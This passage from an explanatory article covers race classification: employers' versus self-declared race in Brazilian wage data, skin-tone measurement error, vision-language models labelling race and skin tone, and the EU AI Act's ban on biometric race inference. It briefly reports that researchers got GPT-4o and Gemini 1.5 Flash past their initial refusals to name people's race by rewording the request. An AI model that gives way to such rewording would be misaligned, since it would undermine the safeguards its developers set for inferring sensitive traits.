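Employers in Brazil's formal economy must report each worker's race to the labour ministry every year. The official manual does not explain how to choose a category, and nobody audits the answers. Human-resources managers told Sant’Anna and colleagues that firms rarely ask the workers. They usually go by the photograph a new employee hands in, or ask the employee's manager. The study's records, from 2003 to 2015, therefore mostly show the race that employers ascribed to workers.

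The electoral court began collecting candidates' self-declared race in 2014. Most candidates are ordinary workers, since about 90% run for part-time seats on municipal councils and about 85% lose. The researchers linked the candidate records to employers' records by tax number rather than by name. They combined Black and brown workers into one non-White group, as Brazilian affirmative-action rules usually do, and left out Asian and Indigenous workers.

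The researchers computed skin tone much as the children's-book study did, but reversed L* so that higher scores mean darker skin. For people with several photographs, they averaged the scores. They expressed scores in standard deviations, each about 11 L* points. Self-declared White and non-White candidates differ by only 0.62 standard deviations on average, so their scores overlap widely. One of the paper's example portraits shows a person who self-declared as brown but whose skin tone is lighter than 90% of the sample.

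### How often the labels disagree

The table covers 1.5 million observations, each of one worker in one year. It gives the percentage of observations in each combination of labels, with the average skin-tone score in brackets.

| | Employer recorded White | Employer recorded non-White |
|---|---|---|
| Worker declared White | 45.2% (−0.32) | 9.7% (−0.11) |
| Worker declared non-White | 17.8% (0.19) | 27.3% (0.45) |

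Employers' labels and workers' self-declared race differ for about 28% of observations, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.43. Employers recorded 40% of self-declared non-White workers as White, and 18% of self-declared White workers as non-White.

Employers disagree with one another about a worker's race almost as often as they disagree with the worker. When workers changed jobs, the new employer put 23% of them in a different category from the old one (kappa 0.51). Some firms record more people as White than others would. In the employment records of about 45 million people, lasting differences between firms accounted for about 30% of the variation in recorded race, and lasting differences between workers for 47%.

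Self-declared race can also change. Sant'Anna and colleagues found that people who ran for office more than once between 2014 and 2024 switched between White and non-White in 16% of cases.

The best evidence that employers aren't just being careless is that disagreement is concentrated among workers with middling skin tones, as the averages in the table suggest. Random slips would be equally common at every skin tone. The researchers also point out that employers' records of gender differ from workers' own declarations only 2% of the time. This check is weaker than it looks, because new employees must show a work card that states their gender but not their race, so employers can copy the gender but have to judge race themselves.

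People who see only a photograph may lean the other way. In *Race, resources, and representation*, Bueno and Dunning (2016) had 1,114 online participants label official photographs of about 5,000 Brazilian politicians, with around three people judging each. All the raters of a photograph chose the same census category only 33% of the time, and they agreed 64% of the time when choosing between just Black and White. For the published version, Bueno and Dunning compared the most common label with the race that about 1,080 of these politicians declared in 2014. The two matched for 65% or 73% of the politicians, depending on how the researchers broke ties.

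Those raters put 33% to 48% of the politicians in a non-White category, while 28% had declared themselves non-White. Employers recorded fewer people as non-White than had declared it, at 37% of observations compared with 45%. Unlike the raters, employers know a person's education and job, but the two groups of candidates also differ. The politicians in the 2014 comparison were running for state or federal office, and people seeking higher office may describe their race differently.

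### Does education make people look whiter?

A worker whose skin-tone score is one standard deviation darker is 11 percentage points more likely to be recorded as non-White. Skin tone only partly explains the recorded race, because employers recorded about 20% of workers with the lightest scores as non-White and over 30% of those with the darkest scores as White.

University-educated workers were also about 10 percentage points more likely to be recorded as White than workers of the same skin-tone score, age and gender who had not reached high school. The difference was 3 points between people in the same firm and occupation. Workers who had earned more in their previous job were more likely to be recorded as White too. Brazilians have long said that status whitens. *Racial and income-based affirmative action in higher education admissions* (2023) recounts, for example, that newspapers lightened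 the skin of the novelist Machado de Assis in pictures as he became famous.

An experiment by Bueno and Dunning gives some reason for doubt. They filmed 24 actors giving a campaign speech, both in a suit and in working-class clothes. Viewers thought the actors had a higher social class when they wore the suit, but clothing hardly changed how viewers saw their race. When the Black actors wore suits, 73% of viewers called them Black, compared with 75% when they wore working-class clothes. However, the researchers deliberately chose actors near the ends of the colour range, and employers disagree mostly about people in the middle. Clothes are also a weaker sign of status than a degree and a job history.

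The comparison between graduates and others holds the skin-tone score constant, not skin tone itself, so errors in the score could also distort the result.

### Is the program "on par" with a person?

Sant'Anna and colleagues checked their program against skin-colour ratings that Bueno and Dunning had collected from the same online participants. Each rater moved a slider from 0 (very light) to 10 (very dark). For 4,826 candidates, the program's score correlated at 0.39 with the average rating, which usually came from three people. The average correlation between raters was 0.37. The researchers conclude that the program agrees with people about as well as people agree with one another.

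This comparison favours the program because its 0.39 is a correlation with the average of three people's ratings, which is easier to match than one person's, while the 0.37 is apparently a correlation between two individuals' ratings.

A fair test would compare one person with the average of three others. Suppose each rating has a variance of 1, of which 0.37 comes from an impression that all raters share and 0.63 from individual error. Averaging three raters leaves the shared part unchanged and divides the error by three, so the variance of the average is 0.37 + 0.63/3 = 0.58. One rater's correlation with the average of three others is then

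0.37 / √0.58 = 0.37 × √3 / √1.74 ≈ 0.49

The program's 0.39 is lower, and with nearly 5,000 candidates the difference is too large to be chance. By the same reasoning, the program accounts for about 24% of the variation in the shared impression and a single rater for 37%, so the program does somewhat worse than a person but is not useless.

*Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?* (Uto, 2026) derives the same result for programs that grade essays, and warns that agreement between two people is too low a standard for a program scored against an average. Real ratings of English learners' fluency show this pattern. In *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (Uehara, 2026), raters had an average correlation of 0.39 with one another, but 0.62 with the average of about 80 raters.

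The calculation assumes that 0.37 is the average correlation between pairs of raters. Sant’Anna and colleagues describe it as the average inter-rater correlation, which normally refers to pairs. If it were instead each rater's correlation with the average of the others, "on par" would be roughly right.

The human ratings were also a rough standard. The slider started at 0, so anyone who left it there rated the candidate very light. The raters came from the online panel of a survey firm, which used quotas to match the population by age, region and similar characteristics. The researchers describe the raters as a representative sample, but they were not drawn at random.

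All 4,826 photographs were grayscale, as candidates' photographs were until 2016. The check therefore does not cover colour pictures, which make up nearly half of those in the wage study. Colour pictures may give slightly better measurements of skin tone. One standard deviation of skin tone measured from colour pictures raises the probability of being recorded as non-White by 11.1 percentage points, compared with 9.0 points for grayscale pictures.

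A more basic limitation is that the program and the raters judged the same picture of each candidate. If the picture was too dark, both could label the candidate's skin as darker than it is, and their labels would still agree. Detecting that error requires a second photograph of the same candidate.

### Why random error shrinks an estimate

As in the colour-meter study, random error in a skin-tone score shrinks the estimated slope to *r*² of its real size, where *r* is the correlation between the scores and real skin tone. To see why, suppose that each score is the person's real skin tone, *T*, plus a random error, *E*. A regression of wages on the score estimates the slope as

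Cov(score, wage) / Var(score)

If the errors have nothing to do with wages, they do not change the covariance on average. But they do make the scores more spread out, which increases the variance. The result is

estimated slope = true slope × Var(*T*) / (Var(*T*) + Var(*E*))

The fraction is the reliability of the score, which equals *r*². Adding more people to the study does not change it.

Some people with the darkest scores have dark skin, while others have an average skin tone but a dark photograph. The second group earns what other people with an average skin tone earn. Workers with the darkest and lightest scores therefore differ less in skin tone, and so in wages, than their scores suggest.

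### What repeated photographs reveal

For people who ran at least twice, Sant’Anna and colleagues randomly divided the photographs into two halves and calculated a score from each. They predicted the score from one half using the other, then estimated how wages change with the predicted score. This gives

corrected slope = Cov(score 2, wage) / Cov(score 2, score 1)

The denominator is now the covariance between two scores. If the errors in different photographs are unrelated, the two scores vary together only because of real skin tone, so this covariance equals Var(*T*) and the shrinkage disappears.

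The correction more than doubled the estimates. A skin tone one standard deviation darker was associated with wages 5.1% lower before the correction and 11.4% lower after it. The associated increase in the probability of being recorded as non-White was 15.2 percentage points before the correction and 34.6 after it. Dividing the original estimates by the corrected ones gives a reliability of about 0.44, so more than half of the variation in these scores was error, even after averaging at least two photographs per person.

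A single photograph is even less reliable. Its reliability would be about 0.28 if everyone in this group had exactly two photographs, and lower if they had more. Howard and colleagues' comparison of mixed photographs with a colour meter implies a similar figure, 0.20. A researcher with one official portrait per person might therefore find only a quarter of the real effect of skin tone.

The correction assumes that errors in the two halves are unrelated. If someone goes back to the same photographer, both halves may share an error, and the corrected estimate will still be too small. Errors related to income are a bigger problem. If better-paid candidates buy brighter portraits, they will look lighter in every photograph, and the method will count the brightness as skin tone.

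The score's low reliability also affects the finding about education. In the full sample, where many people have only one photograph, a one-standard-deviation difference in skin tone changes the probability of a non-White record by 11 percentage points, about a third of the corrected 34.6. If repeat candidates are typical, holding the score constant removes only about a third of any real difference in skin tone between graduates and other workers. If graduates were 0.2 standard deviations lighter, the remaining two-thirds would produce a gap of about 5 points (0.68 × 0.2 × 34.6), or half of the 10-point education effect. Applying the split-photograph correction to this result would show how much of it is due to education, but Sant’Anna and colleagues did not do this.

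### The perception-normalized disparity

The next table gives the wage gap by each measure, first without controls for workers' characteristics and then among workers of the same age, gender and education in the same firm and occupation. The figures are differences in log wages, which the researchers read as percentages. This slightly overstates the larger gaps. For example, a figure of 23.5 corresponds to a gap of about 21%.

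| Measure | Raw gap (%) | Gap within the same job (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Employer recorded non-White | 14.8 | 2.1 |
| Worker declared non-White | 16.3 | 1.9 |
| Skin tone one standard deviation darker | 2.6 | 0.5 |
| Perception-normalized disparity | 23.5 | 8.0 |

Although the employer's label and the worker's own differ for more than a quarter of observations, they give similar wage gaps. The skin-tone gap is in other units and is hard to compare with them. To put it on the same scale, Sant’Anna and colleagues divide it by the effect of skin tone on the employer's label:

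perception-normalized disparity = wage change per unit of skin tone / change in the probability of a non-White record per unit of skin tone

A standard deviation of skin tone lowers wages by 2.6% but changes the label of only 11 workers in 100. If the entire loss came from those changed labels, each would have to lower the worker's wage by about 23.5% (2.6% / 0.11, using rounded figures).

Random error in the photographs cancels out of the ratio because it shrinks the numerator and denominator by the same factor. Among repeat candidates, the ratio is 5.1/15.2 = 0.34 before the split-photograph correction and 11.4/34.6 = 0.33 after it.

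The ratio also helps compare places where employers respond differently to skin tone. Darker skin is associated with a similar wage loss in Brazil's North and Southeast, but it changes the employer's label more than twice as much in the Southeast, so the wage loss per changed label is smaller there. A study of skin tone alone would have missed this difference.

Sant'Anna and colleagues use the ratio to argue that ordinary comparisons exaggerate how much of the racial wage gap comes from differences in productivity. Comparing workers within the same job reduces the wage gap based on employers' labels by 86%, but the normalized gap by 66%. They reason that education and occupation influence the label, so holding these constant removes some of the racial perception they are trying to measure.

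The 23.5% is the causal effect of being seen as non-White only if skin tone is as good as randomly assigned and affects wages only through the employer's racial label. The researchers acknowledge that these assumptions may fail. Darker-skinned workers may have attended worse schools, and employers may prefer lighter skin even among people they consider non-White. If these factors accounted for 1.0 of the 2.6 points, the estimated effect of the label would be 1.6/0.11, or 14.5%, about the same as the raw gap. The researchers therefore present the ratio mainly as a way to rescale skin-tone gaps.

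The ratio does not remove random error in the employers' records, although they also suggest that it does. It would for a continuous measure, but not for a label with two categories. Wrong entries shrink the measured effect of skin tone on the label, as they shrank the estimates for US officials, so the denominator is too small and the ratio too large. If employers accidentally entered the wrong category for 10% of each group, the normalized gap without those mistakes would be about 19%, not 23.5%.

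The ratio also depends on whose label is used. Skin tone predicts the race workers declare better than it predicts the race employers record, and one standard deviation of skin tone raises the probability of a non-White declaration by 15.4 points. Dividing the same 2.6% by 15.4 points gives a normalized gap of 16.8%, almost the same as the raw gap for self-declared race. The large difference between 14.8% and 23.5% is therefore specific to employers' labels, and careless records may explain some of it.

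### Whose perception a study needs

Sant'Anna and colleagues argue that the right label depends on whose perception the study is about, and that for discrimination at work this is the employer's. Self-declared race may be better for describing inequality more broadly, because it may capture differences in social networks or in how people respond to discrimination they have faced or expect, so it can differ from an employer's label without either being wrong.

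Among workers in the same firm and occupation who declared the same race, those whom the employer recorded as non-White earned 1.7% less. With the employer's label held constant, workers who declared themselves non-White earned 1.5% less. The employer's perception of race may affect wages, but wages may also affect that perception, since an employer may be more inclined to see a well-paid recruit as White.

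A fixed cut-off on a machine's skin-tone score cannot replace either employers' labels or self-declared race, because both vary by region. At the same score, gender, age and education, employers in the South were 58 percentage points less likely than those in the North to record a worker as non-White. The gap in workers' own declarations was 54 points. In *Beyond Appearance*, Baerlocher, Caldas and Cavalcanti (2026) used machine analysis of faces to study about 520,000 candidates for local office. They likewise found that municipality explained more of the variation in self-declared race than the other factors they considered.

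## Vision-language models as raters

Each program described so far does one job. FairFace chooses from its own list of races, and CASCo matches skin to a palette. A vision-language model, a general AI model that writes answers to questions about images, can do both. A researcher sends it a photograph with a written question, such as which of six racial categories fits the person or which of ten tones matches the face.

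An image encoder turns the photograph into a series of vectors (lists of numbers). A language model processes these with the words of the question and produces the answer piece by piece. Developers train such models on huge collections of text and pictures, not on faces labelled for this task, so a researcher can add a category by adding a word to the question. Adding a category to FairFace requires labelling faces and retraining the network.

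Labels from a general vision-language model are harder to reproduce, however. Researchers can keep a copy of the FairFace model, which gives the same output for the same photograph every time. A general model's answer may depend on the wording of the question, and the model may refuse to answer. The labels may also change if the provider updates the model, and nobody can repeat the study if the provider withdraws it.

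### Race categories on FairFace's photographs

Some general models came close to FairFace's own classifier in 2024. *Exploring Vision Language Models for Facial Attribute Recognition* (AlDahoul, Tan and colleagues, 2024) tested five models released that year on 10,954 of FairFace's test photographs. With six racial categories, GPT-4o's labels matched the crowd workers' 76.4% of the time, compared with 77.7% for FairFace's classifier. GPT-4o mini scored 75.4%, Gemini 1.5 Flash 68.9%, PaliGemma 68.1% and LLaVA-NeXT 64.9%. When East Asian and Southeast Asian were separate categories, GPT-4o fell to 68% and FairFace's classifier to 72%.

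This was a good result for GPT-4o, because FairFace's classifier was trained on labels made in the same way as the test labels. Such training helps a lot. PaliGemma's score rose from 68.1% to 81.1% after AlDahoul and colleagues trained it on FairFace.

Atabuzzaman and Thomas (2026), in *Reliability Challenges in Diffusion Vision-Language Models*, tested nine smaller open models on 1,988 FairFace photographs, with equal numbers from each race and gender. The table gives the percentage of faces in each group for which the model's answer matched the label when the pictures included some background. Random guessing would score 14%.

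| Model (year) | Black | East Asian | Indian | Latino | Middle Eastern | Southeast Asian | White | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5 (2024) | 90 | 92 | 70 | 54 | 58 | 42 | 80 | 69 |
| Qwen2.5-VL (2025) | 87 | 87 | 76 | 39 | 54 | 51 | 84 | 68 |
| Dream-VL (2025) | 92 | 94 | 76 | 52 | 48 | 36 | 79 | 68 |
| LLaVA-1.5 (2023) | 84 | 96 | 75 | 52 | 33 | 20 | 62 | 60 |
| Dimple (2025) | 92 | 93 | 56 | 25 | 38 | 34 | 79 | 60 |
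| LaViDa-LLaDA (2025) | 73 | 81 | 73 | 6 | 20 | 23 | 78 | 51 |
| LaViDa-Dream (2025) | 95 | 96 | 49 | 12 | 24 | 5 | 62 | 49 |
| LLaDA-V (2025) | 54 | 81 | 36 | 23 | 29 | 52 | 57 | 47 |
| MMaDA (2025) | 52 | 32 | 24 | 2 | 21 | 0 | 35 | 24 |

The best models do poorly on the same groups as FairFace's classifier and human raters do. But ambiguous faces don't explain all the errors, because different models make different ones. LaViDa-Dream and LaViDa-LLaDA have the same image encoder and training procedure but different language models. When the pictures showed only the face, LaViDa-Dream labelled 63% of Latino faces East Asian, while LaViDa-LLaDA most often labelled them Indian (37%) or White (24%). A researcher's count of Asians could therefore depend on the language model used.

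The background also affects how models label faces. LLaVA-1.5 matched the label for 24% of Latino faces without the background and 52% with it, while its match rate for White faces fell from 80% to 62%. Clothing and surroundings may be legitimate evidence of how others see someone. But in a study of whether newspapers show Latinos mostly in farm work, a model that uses the field behind a person to label them Latino will bias the results toward finding that they do.

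Scores also depend heavily on the benchmark. CLIP, a 2021 model that measures how well a picture matches a phrase, scored 70.7% on FairFace with six categories. In *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* (2026), it scored 95.3% on 1,832 AI-generated faces, and FairFace's classifier scored 95.7%. That benchmark had only four races and used the race named in each picture's prompt as the label. Image generators also probably draw typical-looking members of each group, so these scores are weak evidence of how well either model labels photographs of real people.

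### Refusals and wording

GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 at first refused to name anyone's race. After AlDahoul and colleagues reworded the request, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash answered, but the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro still refused. Refusals leave some photographs unlabelled, and if a model refuses more often for some groups than for others, the labelled photographs no longer represent the original collection.

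Vision-language models can give an answer even when the photograph doesn't contain enough evidence for one. In *FairLens*, Khazaie, Radwan and Raza (2026) found that models routinely inferred people's qualifications, illness or professional role from their faces. The weakest model did so for 99% of the questions that could not be answered from its input.

*Ask Me Again Differently* (Malik, Abdullah and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence on wording. It introduces a benchmark called GRAS and tests five small open models: BLIP-2 and LLaVA-1.5 (both 2023), PaliGemma 2 (2024), and Phi-4-multimodal and Qwen2.5-VL (both 2025). The researchers asked each model about 100 personality traits for each of 5,010 photographs and worded every question in five ways. For example, one version asks whether the person is brave, another whether the person looks brave, and a third whether "brave"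 could describe the person. The probability of a "yes" differed significantly between wordings, and in one example Qwen2.5-VL gave different answers about the same picture.

Labels for race and skin tone may be less sensitive to wording than labels for bravery, because skin is visible in a photograph and bravery is not. Asking whether someone looks brave is also slightly different from asking whether they are brave, and with thousands of photographs even a tiny difference in the answers can be statistically significant. A researcher can easily check the effect of wording by asking for the same label in several wordings and calculating kappa between the sets of answers, as if each wording were a separate rater.

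### Three models and 60 people on the Monk scale

*Colorism in Multimodal AI* (Maurya, Shukla and Panat, 2026), a paper from a student workshop at the computational linguistics conference EACL, compared models with people on rating skin tone. The researchers used MST-E, Google's set of 1,515 photographs of 19 people with Monk-scale labels. They showed each model one photograph at a time, along with a picture of the scale's ten tones, and required a number as the answer. They asked each model about every photograph three times.

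The human raters, who had no training, answered an online survey advertised in a library and another building at the Technical University of Munich. About 210 people started it and 60 finished, rating 108 photographs each.

The table compares them with two specialised programs, SkinToneNet and the CASCo software from the Mexican study. Matias and colleagues, who developed SkinToneNet, tested both programs on MST-E.

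| Rater | Exact match | Within one step | Average error (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini (2025) | 35% | at least 72% | 0.93 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite (2025) | 27% | at least 75% | 0.98 |
| GPT-4o mini (2024) | 19% | at least 46% | 1.35 |
| Best of the 60 people | 37% | at least 43% | 1.20 |
| Average of the 60 people | 26% | at least 28% | 1.46 |
| SkinToneNet (2026) | 40% | 86% | – |
| CASCo | 14% | 45% | – |

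Maurya and colleagues don't report how many answers were within one step, but their other figures imply a minimum. Each wrong answer adds at least 1 to the total error, and each answer wrong by two steps or more adds at least 2. For GPT-5 mini, 65% of answers were wrong and the average error was 0.93, so at most 0.93 − 0.65 = 28% were wrong by two steps or more, and at least 72% were within one step. The true shares within one step could be much higher than these minimums, especially for the human raters.

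The paper also groups the tones into light (1 to 3), fair (4 to 6) and dark (7 to 10). GPT-5 mini chose the right band 81% of the time, Gemini 79%, GPT-4o mini 71% and the average person 59%. The paper gives no error rates for individual tones, so a model could be much less accurate for dark skin than for light skin without the results showing it.

GPT-5 mini clearly did better than the average untrained person. The paper also describes it as better than the best person on every measure, but that person had slightly more exact matches. The human figures are for single ratings, while researchers usually average ratings from several people, which removes some random error. Asking one model three times probably removes less, because its answers are likely to share mistakes.

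The sample also contains few people, with about 80 photographs of each, so a model that consistently misjudges one person gets about 5% of the photographs wrong. The 8-point difference in exact matches between GPT-5 mini and Gemini could come from just two people.

The researchers left out refusals, empty answers and answers they couldn't read as a number. This removed about 2% of the answers from GPT-5 mini and Gemini but 26% from GPT-4o mini. Counting the missing answers as wrong would lower GPT-4o mini's exact matches from 19% to 14%. If its missing answers were mostly for badly lit photographs, its reported average error is also too low.

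The difference between GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 mini shows how much changing models could affect a long study. If a researcher labelled the first ten years of a photo archive with one model and the next ten with the other, an apparent change in skin tone might come from the models. Recording the exact model version helps others interpret the labels. Relabelling a fixed set of photographs after every model change would show whether the labels have shifted.

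### Auditing generated portraits

Maurya and colleagues then used GPT-5 mini to test whether image generators draw richer people with lighter skin. They asked three generators for ID-style portraits of people in 210 occupations, described as either "from a high income family" or "from a low income family". Half of the prompts also asked for a plain background, a neutral expression and no make-up. After removing failed pictures, they had 2,515 portraits. GPT-5 mini rated the skin tone in each one on the Monk scale, where higher numbers mean darker skin.

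| Generator | Average tone, high income | Average tone, low income | Tones 1–5, high income | Tones 1–5, low income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image (2025) | 2.88 | 4.42 | 100% | 84% |
| GPT-5 Image mini (2025) | 3.52 | 5.13 | 98% | 60% |
| Grok-2 Image (2024) | 4.26 | 5.06 | 91% | 65% |

All three generators gave people from low-income families darker skin, by about 1.5, 1.6 and 0.8 steps. The stricter prompts reduced the differences slightly, but the reduction could be due to chance. Skin tone also varied by occupation, with auto rickshaw drivers and shepherds among the darkest and pharmacists and data scientists among the lightest. Some job titles, such as "boda boda driver", suggest a country, but this can't explain the income result because every occupation appears equally often at both income levels.

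The difference in averages is more reliable than the share of portraits with light skin. If GPT-5 mini rated every portrait too light or too dark by the same amount, the difference would stay the same, but the share would change because many portraits are close to the dividing line between tones 5 and 6. If every rating were one step too light, for example, the share for GPT-5 Image mini's low-income portraits would be about 25% instead of 60%, assuming the scores roughly follow a bell curve.

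An error related to income would be more serious. The prompts don't control clothing, and if GPT-5 mini rates people in expensive clothes as lighter, as humans do in "money whitening", some of the difference would come from the rater instead of the generator. Labelling the faces again with the clothes cropped out would test this. Maurya and colleagues also point out that they tested GPT-5 mini on real photographs, not generated ones.

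### TrueSkin and difficult lighting

General models did much worse on *TrueSkin* (Lu, 2025), a test designed to include difficult lighting. Its 7,299 pictures vary in the colour, strength and direction of the light. One shows a woman under strong red light whose skin looks pale only in a small patch that the light doesn't reach. Six annotators sorted the pictures into dark, brown, tan, medium, light and pale, trying to judge the person's actual skin tone rather than how it looked in the picture. Lu kept only pictures on which at least four annotators agreed.

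A network that Lu trained on these labels matched 74% of them. Of five open general models, Janus-Pro (2025) did best at 49%, followed by Llama 3.2 (2024) at 44%, Qwen2.5-VL (2025) at 43%, Phi-3.5 (2024) at 41% and LLaVA-NeXT (2024) at 40%. A conventional program that grouped skin pixels and calculated the typology angle matched 25%, hardly better than the 23% that would result from labelling everyone dark.

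Overall, the general models labelled skin too light. They often put tan, medium and pale skin in other categories, usually brown or light. But they also labelled many brown-skinned people dark, so shifting every label by the same amount would not correct the errors.

Some of these errors may come from the vocabulary. Lu asked each model for one word and then assigned that word to a category. Lu counted "black" as dark, so a model that used it as a racial term for someone with brown skin was marked wrong. A model could get "medium" right only by choosing a word such as "beige" or "yellow". But accuracy was similar when the models were offered the six labels as options, so vocabulary probably explains only part of the gap. Asking for the colour as numbers failed in most cases.

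The trained network also had an advantage because three-quarters of the pictures came from a single image generator, FLUX.1-dev, and the network could learn how that generator renders each tone. On a separate collection of medical photographs with Fitzpatrick labels, which don't correspond exactly to Lu's categories, the network's label matched exactly for 31% of the photographs and was within one type for 79%.

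Special training therefore helps, but how much depends on the test. On MST-E, SkinToneNet's exact-match rate was only five points higher than that of GPT-5 mini, which was newer than Lu's models and was shown the scale when answering. Newer general models may narrow the gap further. In a comparison of age estimates summarised by Fraunhofer AISEC, a German research institute, only one of 22 specialised programs remained competitive with general models such as GPT-5.2 (2025) and Gemini 3 Flash (2025). But age has a factual answer, so better models won't necessarily agree more closely with people's judgements of race.

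### Why matching MST-E is not matching a colour meter

The MST-E labels are human judgements rather than colour-meter readings, so a high score means that a model's ratings closely match those of Ellis Monk and Google's researchers, but doesn't establish that the model measures skin tone accurately.

Human raters' skin tone labels could differ a lot from actual skin lightness. Cook and colleagues found that raters using the Monk scale placed Black people about two steps darker than White people with equally light skin. GPT-5 mini's average error against the MST-E labels was less than one step, but if those labels contain a similar bias, a model could match every label and still rate Black people darker than White people with equally light skin.

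The scale is also not a precise colour standard. *A Lightweight Differentiable Method for Real-Time Skin Rendering and Digitization* (2026) points out that the scale's reference colours have no calibrated lighting.

For the generated portraits, human judgement is arguably the right standard, since the people in them don't exist and what matters is how viewers see them. A study of real people's skin needs to test the model against meter readings, and Cu and colleagues note that nobody can take these from existing photographs. Researchers would have to measure and photograph new volunteers, including Black and White people with the same readings, and check whether the model gives those people the same rating.

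## The European Union's ban on inferring race from faces

Since 2 February 2025, the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, has banned many systems that infer race from faces. It makes exceptions for labelling datasets and for scientific research, but it is unclear how far these protect social scientists who use such systems.

### What the ban covers

Article 5(1)(g) of the AI Act forbids anyone to market, supply or use "biometric categorisation systems" that sort individual people in order to work out their race, their sexual orientation or sex life, their religion or philosophy, their politics, or whether they belong to a trade union. Age and gender are not on the list. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the current text.

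A biometric categorisation system is an AI system that assigns people to categories using biometric data. Biometric data is personal data produced by technical processing of someone's physical or behavioural characteristics, such as a facial image. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* notes that this definition is broader than the one in the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, because the GDPR definition covers only data that can single out one person. The ban can therefore cover a system that outputs seven race probabilities for a face, even if nobody could recognise the person from them.

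The *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explain how the European Commission interprets the ban. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, national authorities have been able to enforce the ban since August 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

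The ban applies only when a system categorises people individually. A system probably still meets this condition if only totals are published. The European Commission gives an example of individual categorisation in which a system estimates ethnicity from faces to count demographic groups. The Future of Privacy Forum presents the same example as group-level analysis that the ban does not cover. The Commission's reading fits the technology better, because FairFace labels each face before anyone adds up the labels.

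Whether the ban applies also depends on how someone produces a race label. The table shows how the ban's conditions apply to methods described earlier, before any exceptions.

| Method | Does it meet the conditions? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| FairFace, on photographs of living people | Yes | It infers a race for each face |
| A vision-language model asked for a person's race | Yes | It makes the same inference |
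| Human coders labelling by eye | No | No AI system makes the inference |
| Surname and place of residence | No | Names and addresses are not biometric data |
| FairFace, on AI-generated portraits | Probably not | The faces do not belong to real people |
| A program that measures skin tone | Unsettled | It depends on what the score is for |

If one researcher paid a crowd worker to label a politician's race and another used FairFace, only the second would need an exception from the ban, even if the labels were the same. The GDPR would still apply to both researchers.

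FairFace predicts ascribed race, meaning the race that strangers would assign to a person. That is a weak basis for arguing that it does not infer "their race". The harms that the European Commission wants to prevent include a business denying someone a service because it considers them to be of a certain race, and that harm depends on ascribed race. Poor accuracy is also unlikely to be a defence, because the Commission's examples of banned systems include one that is merely claimed to deduce race from a voice.

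### The "Uyghur alarm" reports

One case shows the kind of harm that such rules aim to prevent. In December 2020 the *Washington Post* and IPVM, a research firm that covers the surveillance industry, reported on a 2018 Huawei document. Huawei had tested face-recognition software from Megvii, another Chinese company, on its own video equipment. The software could estimate people's age, sex and ethnicity, and could send an alert when it detected the face of a Uyghur, a member of a mostly Muslim minority. The document listed this "Uyghur alarm" among the functions that had passed the test. At the time, the Chinese government was holding large numbers of Uyghurs in detention camps.

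Huawei replied that this was only a test, that the function had not been used in the real world, and that it supplied general-purpose products rather than custom algorithms. Megvii said that it did not design its systems to target or label ethnic groups. The document is evidence that the function was tested, but not that the police used it. Still, Megvii's reply is hard to reconcile with a function whose only purpose was to pick out one ethnic group.

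Where Uyghurs are a small minority, such an alarm would probably flag many people who are not Uyghurs, for the same reason that classifiers overcount small groups of officials. A more accurate alarm would cause fewer mistaken stops but make it easier to persecute Uyghurs, which is the main objection to it.

The EU's ban may not cover an alarm like this one. Article 5(1)(g) mentions race but not ethnic origin, while the GDPR mentions both. The article also exempts "categorizing of biometric data in the area of law enforcement", which police could read as permission. The European Commission interprets the exemption more narrowly, as covering the labelling or filtering of datasets that police acquired lawfully, for example to help identify victims of child abuse. Under that interpretation, an alarm on a live camera would not be exempt.

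### Why companies withdrew race labels

Some companies had stopped selling race labels before the EU banned them. *The Intercept* reported in 2018 that IBM sold video software that could tag people as "Asian", "Black" or "White". In June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, IBM's chief executive wrote to the US Congress that the company no longer offered general-purpose face recognition or analysis software, and that it opposed using such technology for mass surveillance and racial profiling.

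Microsoft gave similar reasons in 2022 when it announced it would retire the emotion, gender and age labels in its face-analysis service. It warned that customers could use predictions of sensitive attributes to stereotype people, discriminate against them or unfairly deny them services. The announcement did not concern race, but the same reasoning applies.

A company that withdraws a label can stop its own customers from misusing it, but other tools remain available. FairFace is free to download, and nobody checks how people use it. Social scientists who had relied on commercial services could switch to it, and so could the shops and police forces that the companies were worried about.

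### The exceptions for datasets and research

The ban exempts "any labelling or filtering of lawfully acquired biometric datasets", and a collection of images can be such a dataset. The European Commission says that developers may need to label people by sensitive characteristics so that a dataset does not over-represent one group. Its other examples include sorting patients' pictures by skin colour to help diagnose cancer. The Commission does not mention social research, but the exemption covers "any" labelling, without specifying a purpose.

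The Act also excludes AI systems developed and supplied solely for scientific research. Any other AI system that scientists use for research remains subject to the Act, according to recital 25 of the Council of the EU's text. Another exclusion covers research on AI systems before they reach the market, which helps a team developing a classifier more than a sociologist using a finished one.

The Act also exempts free and open-source software, but not for practices that Article 5 bans. It can apply to researchers outside the EU if people use their system's output in the EU.

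The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 but left Article 5(1)(g) and the research exclusions unchanged. Its new bans in Article 5 cover AI-generated sexual images made without consent and child sexual abuse material.

The main change for race labels is Article 4a, published with the other amendments on EUR-Lex, the EU's official law database. Previously, the Act let only the providers of "high-risk" AI systems process sensitive personal data to detect and correct bias. Organisations that use those systems, and the providers and users of other AI systems, may now do so too if it is strictly necessary. They must first establish that synthetic or anonymised data would not work, must not share the sensitive data, and must delete it once they have corrected the bias.

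The amendments also postponed until 2 December 2027 the rules for many high-risk systems, including those that categorise people by sensitive characteristics but fall outside the ban.

### Three uses

A shop that uses cameras to guess each customer's race, so it can choose advertisements or decide whom to watch, is clearly breaking the law. It uses an AI system to infer individual people's race from their faces, and it isn't doing research. The Act exempts minor features that the main service technically cannot do without, such as a filter that shows how a product would look on the customer, but a shop can sell its goods without knowing anyone's race.

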